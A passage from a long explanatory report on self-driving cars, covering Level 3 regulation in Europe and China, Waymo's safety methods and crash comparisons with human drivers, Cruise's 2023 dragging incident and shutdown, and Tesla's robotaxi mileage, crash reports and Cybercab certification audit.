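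Supporters of Level 3 can reply that Regulation 157 already covers the driver who does not respond. The car keeps driving during the warning and then stops, so a driver who responds too slowly causes an inconvenient stop rather than an immediate crash. Stopping in a traffic jam at 60 km/h is a modest risk. Level 3 cars are also designed to let drivers look away, which many already do in Level 2 cars on the assumption that the car will cope.

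This reply is weaker at higher speeds. A car that stops in a motorway lane while others pass at 130 km/h is a serious hazard, so it needs to be able to cross traffic to the hard shoulder. A maker whose car can reliably do this and handle every sudden obstacle has done much of the engineering that Level 4 requires. A low speed limit makes the handover safer and the car cheaper to build, but it also means the owner can rarely use the system.

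Neither side has much real-world evidence, because makers have put so few Level 3 cars on the road. The handover may work well in traffic jams, as the regulation's limits suggest it should. The commercial case against those limits is stronger, since the two makers that tried to sell a jam-only system in Germany found too few buyers.

### China's permits

China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models on 15 December 2025, as the German makers were preparing to withdraw. A Changan saloon may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing, and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S may do so at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing. Eight days later, three Arcfox cars received the country's first Level 3 licence plates, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025).

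In China, the rules for drivers resemble the UN's. Drivers may look away, but may not unfasten their seat belt, leave the seat or close their eyes for long, as People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* explains. The system also needs a good network connection and satellite signal.

A Changan executive told People's Daily that only the pilot's operators, not private owners, could run the approved eyes-off cars, although the public could book rides through an app. China began preparing the pilot in 2023. China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) lists BYD, Nio, FAW and SAIC among the other participants. Trials in Shanghai covered more than 750 kilometres of road in the Pudong district, but only on clear days and at no more than 80 km/h, according to City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving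 Has Arrived, With Caveats*.

The government has continued to prepare for a larger market. In August 2026 it published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). By late October the ministry was working on a second batch of approvals, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (2026) reported that in November Guangdong, BYD's home province, urged carmakers to apply for Level 3 approval as part of a plan to increase consumer spending.

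Tests are also moving to speeds at which eyes-off driving would be useful on an open motorway. BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h and has put several cars on the road, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). The permit does not allow BYD to sell the system.

### The next dates

Volkswagen has the earliest target of the major foreign carmakers. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* reports that the company is testing in Hefei and aims to deliver Level 3 cars in China in the second half of 2027. GM announced in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off motorway driving in 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. Mercedes has not given WardsAuto a date for its faster system.

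These plans address the main weakness of the first products, that they worked only in slow traffic. They do not remove the cost of duplicated parts, and cheaper Level 2 systems will keep improving. S&P Global Mobility (2026) forecast in April that Level 3 would remain a niche until 2030, while advanced Level 2 systems became the usual choice.

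## 2017 to 2026: taxis with no driver

Waymo avoided the Level 3 handover by building a car that has no human driver to take over. In November 2017, about a year after becoming a separate company, it began running cars with no one in the driver's seat on public roads in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. By late 2026 it had about 4,000 driverless taxis. To develop this service, Waymo paid people to supervise the cars until it judged the cars ready to drive without them, and it still does this in each new city.

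### How Waymo removed the driver

Waymo starts in a new city by mapping it. In August 2026 it announced its first German city, and AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the first steps as mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. The map records kerbs, lanes, signs and traffic lights. A car can locate itself to within a few centimetres by matching its lidar readings to the map, so its software can concentrate on whatever is moving or has changed.

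The cars use cameras, lidar and radar. Radar works in fog and heavy rain, and it measures an object's speed from the change in frequency of the reflected waves. Waymo's newest taxi, a van called the Ojai, has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars.

Safety drivers then supervise the cars over millions of miles. Once a safety driver takes over, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed, so Waymo simulates what would have happened. Engineers rebuild the scene from the car's recordings and run the software as if the driver had not taken over, while models of the other road users react to it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) used this method on 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators, and counted simulated collisions alongside real ones. The Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle in only one of these collisions, a simulated one in which the other driver had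 cut in and braked immediately.

Such a count is more useful than a bare number of interventions because it separates the takeovers that prevented a crash from those that did not. However, its accuracy depends on the models. If the simulated cyclist swerves more skilfully than a real one would, the count misses a collision.

Before removing the driver, Waymo writes a safety case, a structured argument, supported by test results, that the car is safe enough for a particular place. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that nobody had found a fully satisfactory way to compare a driverless car with human drivers. Waymo chose to compare its software with a driver who is behaving safely. In its later tests of collision avoidance, the model driver is always sober and looking at the hazard. Waymo sets the passing standard itself, so outsiders have to judge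 the argument largely by the crashes that follow.

Waymo also admitted passengers in stages. It opened a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018 with safety drivers in the cars, and in 2019 gave a small group of customers rides without them. In October 2020 it opened the driverless service to the public, in an area of about 50 square miles. Its own employees took the first driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. Los Angeles followed in 2024. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026.

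### The miles needed to prove safety

A company could try to show, by running its cars and counting deaths, that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's report for the US research institute RAND, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show this.

Suppose that a fleet has a fixed chance *F* of a fatal failure in each mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*, which for a very small *F* is almost exactly e^(−*nF*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *F*, the company needs a record so clean that a fleet with rate *F* would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

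e^(−*nF*) = 0.05, so *nF* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *n* ≈ 3/*F*.

Driving *n* miles without a death is evidence that a fleet's death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a fleet is at least that safe would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need about 12 and a half years to drive that far.

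If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. With two deaths, it becomes 6.3 and the distance rises to about 578 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. The company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

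Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the other cars. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and another vehicle then hit and killed him. The Waymo seems not to have been at fault in either case. But death rates for human drivers also include crashes where the driver was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to count such crashes for Waymo too. Waymo accepts that it has not yet driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

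The national rate is also a poor match for a city taxi because it includes rural roads, motorways and motorcycles. Fewer people die per mile on slow city streets, so it would take even more miles to show that a driverless taxi has a lower death rate than human drivers there.

### Arguing from less severe crashes

Less severe crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so a company can draw conclusions about them much sooner. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same formula, a fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to demonstrate a rate that low. Every fleet will have some injuries, but a few tens of millions of miles are enough to detect a large difference in the injury rate. Companies therefore report injuries and airbag deployments, and ask the public to infer that deaths will fall as well.

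The inference assumes that the errors that cause minor crashes also cause fatal ones. This is partly true of human drivers, since a distracted person may bump a car in a queue or hit a pedestrian at speed. Another reason to expect fewer deaths is that speeding, drink and distraction play a part in a large share of fatal crashes, and Waymo designed its software to obey speed limits, and the software cannot get drunk.

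A driverless car can also fail in ways that a person rarely does. Its software might handle city junctions very well but occasionally drive at speed into a closed motorway lane where people are working. The car's injury rate could then stay low for years before one such error killed several workers, and minor crashes at junctions would not reveal the danger beforehand.

Waymo has tried to study deaths directly by simulating fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that Waymo's cars would avoid many of the fatal mistakes that people make. They provide little evidence about mistakes that only software makes, because the sample included only crashes between human drivers.

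### Waymo's record against human drivers

According to Waymo, its first million driverless miles, completed in early 2023, included two collisions serious enough for a police report. Waymo researchers have since published two peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million miles. Its main results, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later study of crash types, were 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions, according to Waymo. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* adds that there were 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

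Waymo now updates these comparisons on a public web page, using the crash reports it must file with NHTSA. It builds the human benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. People crash more often in dense districts, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its taxis drive there. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. It does not adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way, which probably favours the human drivers a little.

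The table compares the number of crashes Waymo had over 271.3 million miles, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95% intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's count, with the human figure taken as exact.

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
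| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Any injury: vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94 to 98% |
| Any injury: single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90 to over 99% |
| Any injury: pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Any injury: cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Any injury: motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |
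| Any injury: front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |

The reductions are largest for single-vehicle crashes and for crashes at junctions, where a car benefits greatly from watching every direction at once and stopping at red lights. They are smallest for front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and include those where another driver hits a Waymo from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* examined the mix of crash types among driverless cars instead of the rate per mile, so it did not depend on mileage estimates. It found a similar pattern for junction and single-vehicle crashes.

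Much of the variation between cities in Waymo's reduction in injury crashes comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's rates were nearly the same in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 injury crashes per million miles. The human rates were 6.71 and 1.95, so the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. The advantage doesn't depend on the San Francisco benchmark, since even the smallest reduction, in Los Angeles, was 65%. Dropping the correction for unreported injuries would lower the overall reduction from 82% to about 74%. Only a very large error in the benchmark would remove the advantage.

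### Objections to the comparison

Tesla's figures looked much better against old cars than against new ones, and the same could be true of Waymo's. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, tested this by comparing liability claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general. Against drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain very little of the gap.

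Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, has raised a different objection, that a taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure, while an ordinary car always has a driver. According to The Verge Today (2026), Waymo replied that an empty taxi can still hurt people outside it and that its airbags still deploy. This is a good reply, because airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries did.

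The group also pointed out that Waymo's mileage is a tiny fraction of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. But the uncertainty depends on how many crashes Waymo has had, not on its share of all driving, and 183 injury crashes are enough to establish a large difference. The group is right that Waymo has driven too few miles to establish a difference in deaths.

Other limits are harder to answer. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts have pointed to Waymo's restriction to pre-mapped urban roads and to the rarity of catastrophic crashes. The mileage data are annual averages, so the benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and teenagers, so it shows that Waymo is safer than the current mix of drivers, but not that it is safer than a careful driver. Waymo's staff wrote most of the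 research, but they publish the crash list and the mileage so that other people can repeat the calculations, which Tesla's secrecy makes impossible for FSD.

This evidence is much stronger than any available for supervised cars, because these taxis had no human help beyond occasional advice from remote staff. On city streets in places with little snow, Waymo's taxis injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

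### School buses, floods and closed lanes

Waymo's cars have failed repeatedly in particular situations despite their low crash rate. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing, but Waymo's cars drove past such buses several times. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct the software. The NTSB opened its own inquiry in January 2026 after a series of cases in Austin. That same month, a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another inquiry. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked car and that the taxi had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph.

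In May 2026 Waymo suspended its service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. The company also recalled its fleet for this fault.

The most serious setback came on freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public in 2025. It paused freeway service in May 2026 after its cars had entered closed construction zones. In one case, police chased a taxi as it sped up through a construction zone with a couple inside. The June recall report listed more than a dozen incursions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The recall covered nearly 3,900 cars. Waymo changed the software and returned to the freeways.

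On 5 November three Waymo taxis drove into a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, and that the ban will last until the company proves it has fixed the problem.

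Waymo correctly pointed out that the work-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. They therefore do not appear in the crash comparison, which excludes freeways anyway. But the first fix had evidently not worked, and a car travelling at 65 mph among people on foot has little margin for error. While the ban lasts, Waymo has gone back to human supervision on freeways, where it continues to test with a trained person behind the wheel.

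Crash data also omit the problems that stationary cars cause. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the US magazine Fast Company, reports that many of Waymo's cars froze, although they were supposed to treat a dead signal as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more that day, and workers had to remove about 60 cars by hand. One taxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Human drivers may also hesitate at a dead traffic light, but thousands of them do not make the same mistake at the same moment.

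### Cruise

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016, and by 2023 it was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October that year, a human-driven car there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. It moved about six metres at up to 7 mph with the woman still underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

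Pulling out of traffic is normally the right fallback. Here it did further harm because the software had not detected where the pedestrian was, whereas almost any human driver would have got out to look.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. When they met officials, they played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had kept some officials from seeing the whole video, and that the staff had relied on the video to show what had happened. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The California DMV said it had seen only the part of the video up to the car's first stop and had learned the rest from another agency.

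On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, and admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report. GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

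In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example, arguing that companies with poor safety fail while safer ones survive. Cruise fits this claim well in one respect. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes involving Cruise and Waymo cars in San Francisco when both companies were starting out there.

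| Cars in San Francisco | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 14.1 |
| Uber, human drivers | 15.5 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless public service | 63.9 |

The figure for human drivers probably omits many small bumps that driverless companies have to report, so it is weak evidence of whether either company was safer than a person. Cruise and Waymo, however, operated in the same city under the same reporting rules. Cruise, which later shut down, had a crash rate more than four times Waymo's. With about 44 crashes for Cruise and 14 for Waymo, chance cannot explain the difference.

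Yet the DMV, rather than competition from safer taxis, stopped Cruise, and it acted partly because Cruise had concealed the dragging. If Cruise had reported it at once, the company might have kept its permit and survived the crash. Companies can also fail without a comparable accident. Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 when its owners stopped funding it. Safety problems seem to make owners give up sooner on a company that is already losing a lot of money.

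The claim also applies less well to supervised cars. Tesla has been through fatal crashes, federal inquiries and a recall of two million vehicles, yet it has more paying FSD customers than ever. A crash harms the carmaker less when the driver is responsible. A company that runs driverless taxis has no driver to blame, and it needs a permit that a regulator can withdraw within weeks.

### How large the services have become

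Waymo gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023 and 50,000 a year later. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports more than 500,000 a week in 2026, across 15 metropolitan areas, which is roughly 18 rides a day for each of its approximately 4,000 cars. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* found that crashes involving Waymo cars in the county tripled in 2025 even though the company's crash rate per mile was falling, which the growth in rides explains.

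The service is concentrated in three cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) cites estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, together about two-thirds of the fleet. San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had a few dozen each.

Semafor, citing people familiar with Waymo's plans, reported that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (repeated in Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It would have had to double its fleet in ten weeks to reach the first target. At Waymo's present mileage per car, 20,000 taxis would cover about a billion miles a year. At that rate, driving Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles, which once looked impossible, would take eight or nine years.

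Its American rivals are much smaller. Zoox, owned by Amazon, designed a vehicle with seats that face each other and no steering wheel. The service opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, and late that year Zoox had about 50 vehicles there and in San Francisco. It joined the Uber app in Las Vegas in November 2026.

Motional, which Hyundai controls, followed Waymo's sequence more slowly. It began a pilot in Las Vegas in 2022 with safety operators in the driver's seat. In 2024 it hit a crisis and paused to rebuild its software around large AI models, as Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) and BOL News' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches its first driverless Uber robotaxi service in Las Vegas* recount. Its cars returned to the Uber app in March 2026 with a person at the wheel, and Motional removed that person on 2 December. The driverless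 service started with about 24 cars and does not use highways. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that the pilot had covered more than a million miles, which is a small fraction of Waymo's testing and far too little to establish a rate of serious injury.

Chinese companies run the other large fleets. Baidu's Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in 2025 and reported a peak of 250,000 rides a week that October, about as many as Waymo was giving each week in April. In November 2025 Pony.ai had 961 taxis and planned to exceed 3,000 by the end of 2026, while WeRide had nearly 750, including some in Abu Dhabi. The Pony.ai and WeRide totals include some cars with safety drivers. None of these companies publishes crash and mileage data as detailed as Waymo's, so outsiders can't tell whether their cars are as safe.

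### What limits growth

Cost is one limit on growth. The Jaguar that makes up much of Waymo's fleet retails from $57,000 before the company adds sensors and computers, and GSMinfo reports that Waymo has annual revenue above $350 million but no profit yet. The owner of a supervised car buys, cleans and charges it, and drives it without pay, while a taxi company pays for all of this. Waymo expects the Ojai to be cheaper to deploy, and Hyundai has talked of building tens of thousands of Ioniq 5 taxis for Waymo. Motional says its faster growth depends on less expensive sensors and computers.

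Each new area also needs mapping and testing, although adding streets around an existing service is quicker. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Private buyers expect a car to work on any road they choose, so a driverless car that only works in a few mapped cities would be harder to sell to them than to run as a taxi.

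Weather restricts the choice of cities. Waymo's safety figures come from places with almost no snow, which covers lane markings and changes how a car brakes. Denver, where Waymo opened in September, will test its winter driving, and the Ojai is better equipped for bad weather than the Jaguar. Warm cities have difficult weather too, such as the floods in Georgia and Texas.

Finally, a company needs permission from the places where it operates, or at least from the state. Some San Diego officials objected to Waymo's arrival and asked California for more say over when and where its taxis run. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported that the company received its final approval there in August despite the objections. Drivers in the county have since complained that the taxis take up public charging points. Waymo still cannot pick up passengers at Los Angeles International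 Airport. San Francisco's city government now thinks that the cars work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones, and it keeps them away from large events.

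## 2025 to 2026: Tesla removes its in-car monitors, and the remote staff who remain

On 22 June 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers around Austin in Model Y cars with nobody in the driver's seat. An employee sat in the front passenger seat, ready to stop the car. By November 2026 Tesla was running taxis with no employee on board in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. Tesla and Waymo still employ remote staff who help the cars, and Tesla's staff sometimes drive them.

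### From the passenger seat to a following car

The first service area covered roughly 20 square miles. Most early riders were invited guests who promoted Tesla online, and they posted many videos of trouble-free trips. Other videos showed cars entering the wrong lane, braking suddenly or letting passengers out in the middle of a junction. NHTSA contacted Tesla about those videos the day after the launch.

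A monitor in the passenger seat has less control than a safety driver. They have no pedals and would have to reach across to steer, so they can stop the car but cannot easily swerve round a cyclist.

Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area, which opened on 30 July 2025, has a safety driver behind the wheel of every car. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* attributes this to California's rules. The service area is about 1,100 square miles, larger than any of Tesla's driverless areas.

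On 22 January 2026 Tesla began running a few Austin taxis with only passengers inside. At first, Tesla staff monitored these taxis from cars that followed them. Driverless rides reached Dallas and Houston in April and Florida in July. The table gives the size of each area in early December 2026 and the miles its taxis had driven with no employee on board by 18 October.

| Area | First driverless rides | Square miles | Driverless miles |
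|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 22 January 2026 | 690 | 2,118,015 |
| Dallas | 18 April | 150 | 608,130 |
| Houston | 18 April | 254 | 225,964 |
| Miami | 3 July | 59 | 46,262 |
| Orlando | 21 July | 26 | 61,053 |
| Tampa | 21 July | 24 | 53,117 |
| Fort Worth | 2 November | 144 | Not yet open |
| San Antonio | 9 November | 274 | Not yet open |

Tesla's service area in Austin is about 4.6 times the size of Waymo's, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs*. A large area does not guarantee a usable service. In the spring, when Tesla had few cars, a Reuters reporter needed nearly two hours for a five-mile trip across Dallas that normally takes 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Some cars also left passengers a 15-minute walk or more from where they wanted to go. The taxis still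 avoided motorways in early December, although Musk said that would change soon.

### How many cars

Tesla does not publish the size of its fleet, so the best evidence is the Texas register of vehicles authorised to run without a driver. In early September it listed about 420 Tesla taxis, including 45 Cybercabs, a two-seat model designed without a steering wheel or pedals. By 21 October it listed 449 Cybercabs and 362 Model Ys. Four days later, *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, an article on the French Tesla owners' site Tesla Mag, reported a count of 970 vehicles.

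A car on the register may be parked, in testing or waiting for repair. In June, independent counts found only a few dozen active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026).

Many of Tesla's driverless taxis still appeared to be lightly used in October. The fleet covered about 75,000 miles a day in the week to 25 October. That is fewer than 80 miles a day for each car on the Texas register, even though the total includes miles driven in Florida. A Waymo taxi averages nearly 140 miles a day.

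### What each mileage figure counts

Between July and December 2026 Tesla published several totals for its taxis, and they do not all count the same thing.

| Date | Miles | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 2.4 million | Paid miles, including those with an employee on board |
| 22 July | 380,000 | Miles with no employee on board |
| 3 September | 1 million | Miles with no employee on board |
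| 18 October | 3.11 million | The same, for the period covered by Tesla's safety report |
| About 21 October | 3.3 million | The running counter on the same web page |
| 25 October | 3.64 million | The running counter |
| 2 December | 10 million | "Autonomous miles", which Tesla did not define |

The driverless figures for July and early September come from *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) and *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). The two October totals that newspapers quoted, 3.1 million and 3.3 million, are consistent because one stops at the end of the reporting period and the other continues past it. Both exclude the Bay Area.

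The December figure is harder to reconcile with them. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether Tesla had included supervised rides or testing. At October's pace of 75,000 miles a day, the driverless counter would have reached about 6.5 million by 2 December. Reaching 10 million by then would have required an average of about 167,000 miles a day, more than twice that pace. This is possible, since Tesla added two cities and moved to 24-hour service in November. But until Tesla explains the figure, 3.64 million is the last total that clearly counts only miles without an employee in the car.

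### What zero injuries can show

Tesla's safety report lists no deaths, no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit in the 3.11 million miles. The lack of deaths is almost meaningless. At the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used for American drivers, even 3.3 million miles would bring only about 0.04 deaths:

3.3 million × 1.09 ÷ 100 million ≈ 0.036.

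Average human drivers would have had about a 96% chance of covering that distance without a death. A fleet ten times as deadly would still have had a 70% chance.

The other zeros vary in strength as evidence. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions over the same distance, 4.1 collisions with an airbag deployment, and 0.52 with a pedestrian or cyclist. If Tesla's cars had the same underlying rates as human drivers, the chance of no injury collisions would be about one in 9,000, and of no airbag deployments about one in 60. The chance of hitting no pedestrian or cyclist would be about 60%, so that zero is weak evidence. The injury figure is strong evidence of a lower rate if Tesla has counted correctly and its human benchmark suits the streets where its cars drove.

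However, the count includes only collisions in which the taxi made first contact, according to Tesla Mag. As an example of an excluded crash, Tesla describes one in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a taxi waiting at a stop sign and someone went to hospital.

In a second, less clear case, a Model Y taxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, according to a September 2026 report to NHTSA reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. One of the two passengers said they had sought medical care. The federal file lists this as a minor injury with hospitalisation, but the passenger's claim does not prove that the pothole hurt them.

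At Waymo's rate of injury crashes, counted regardless of fault, about two would occur in 3.11 million miles. If both of these Tesla cases belong in the count, Tesla's rate would be about the same. With so few crashes, Tesla's true rate could also be several times higher or lower than Waymo's.

### Forty-three crash reports

By November 2026, NHTSA's file on driverless systems contained 43 reports of crashes involving Tesla taxis, up from 22 in July. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph and reports no crashes on a highway. The highest speed was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*. Some taxis clipped the mirrors of other vehicles, and one hit a dog, which survived.

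Critics used an earlier set of these reports to argue that the taxis were dangerous. According to Fortune (2026), Electrek estimated in February 2026 that the taxis had crashed once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, and perhaps a crash of any kind once every 200,000. The comparison is unfair to Tesla, since few people would count a 1 mph scrape against a pole as a crash. The crashes still suggest that the taxis handled tight spaces poorly, even with a monitor on board.

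Nobody outside Tesla can properly calculate a more recent crash rate, because the 43 reports include cars with a monitor on board and the published mileage excludes them. Motorhead argues that taxi crashes have been rising faster than miles, but this mismatch makes that hard to establish.

Tesla also redacted its descriptions of taxi crashes until May 2026. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) found that the company had amended a July 2025 report five months later to add a hospitalisation. Waymo publishes much more, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety still judged federal reporting on its cars inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

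Eight reports across two federal files involve the Cybercab. Four cover incidents in the Austin taxi service, all at 5 mph or less and without injury. In two of these, another vehicle hit the Cybercab. In a third, a Cybercab with a passenger drove over a raised edge in a car park, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb.

The other four Cybercabs were test cars with a steering wheel and a driver, and Tesla reports them as Level 2. One hit a car on a Philadelphia highway at 53 mph, and two other crashes caused minor injuries. Tesla has kept its descriptions of the crashes confidential, so it is unclear whether the software, the test driver or someone else was at fault. The higher speeds matter because Tesla wants its taxis to use highways too.

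### The Cybercab's missing brake pedal

The Cybercab entered paid service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the agency checks compliance afterwards. NHTSA (2026) wants to know how Tesla certified a car without permanent pedals, a steering wheel or mirrors, and how far it relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars.

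The Cybercab's design is particularly hard to reconcile with one standard, under which "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand*, 2026). NHTSA has proposed changing that rule for driverless vehicles, but the old wording still applies. The agency has also asked whether Tesla certified the Cybercab with temporary controls and then removed them.

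In mid-September NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests, which Tesla must answer under oath. Tesla faces penalties of up to $139 million, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Tesla with Amazon's Zoox, which instead applied for an exemption from the standards for its own taxi without a steering wheel. NHTSA approved the exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

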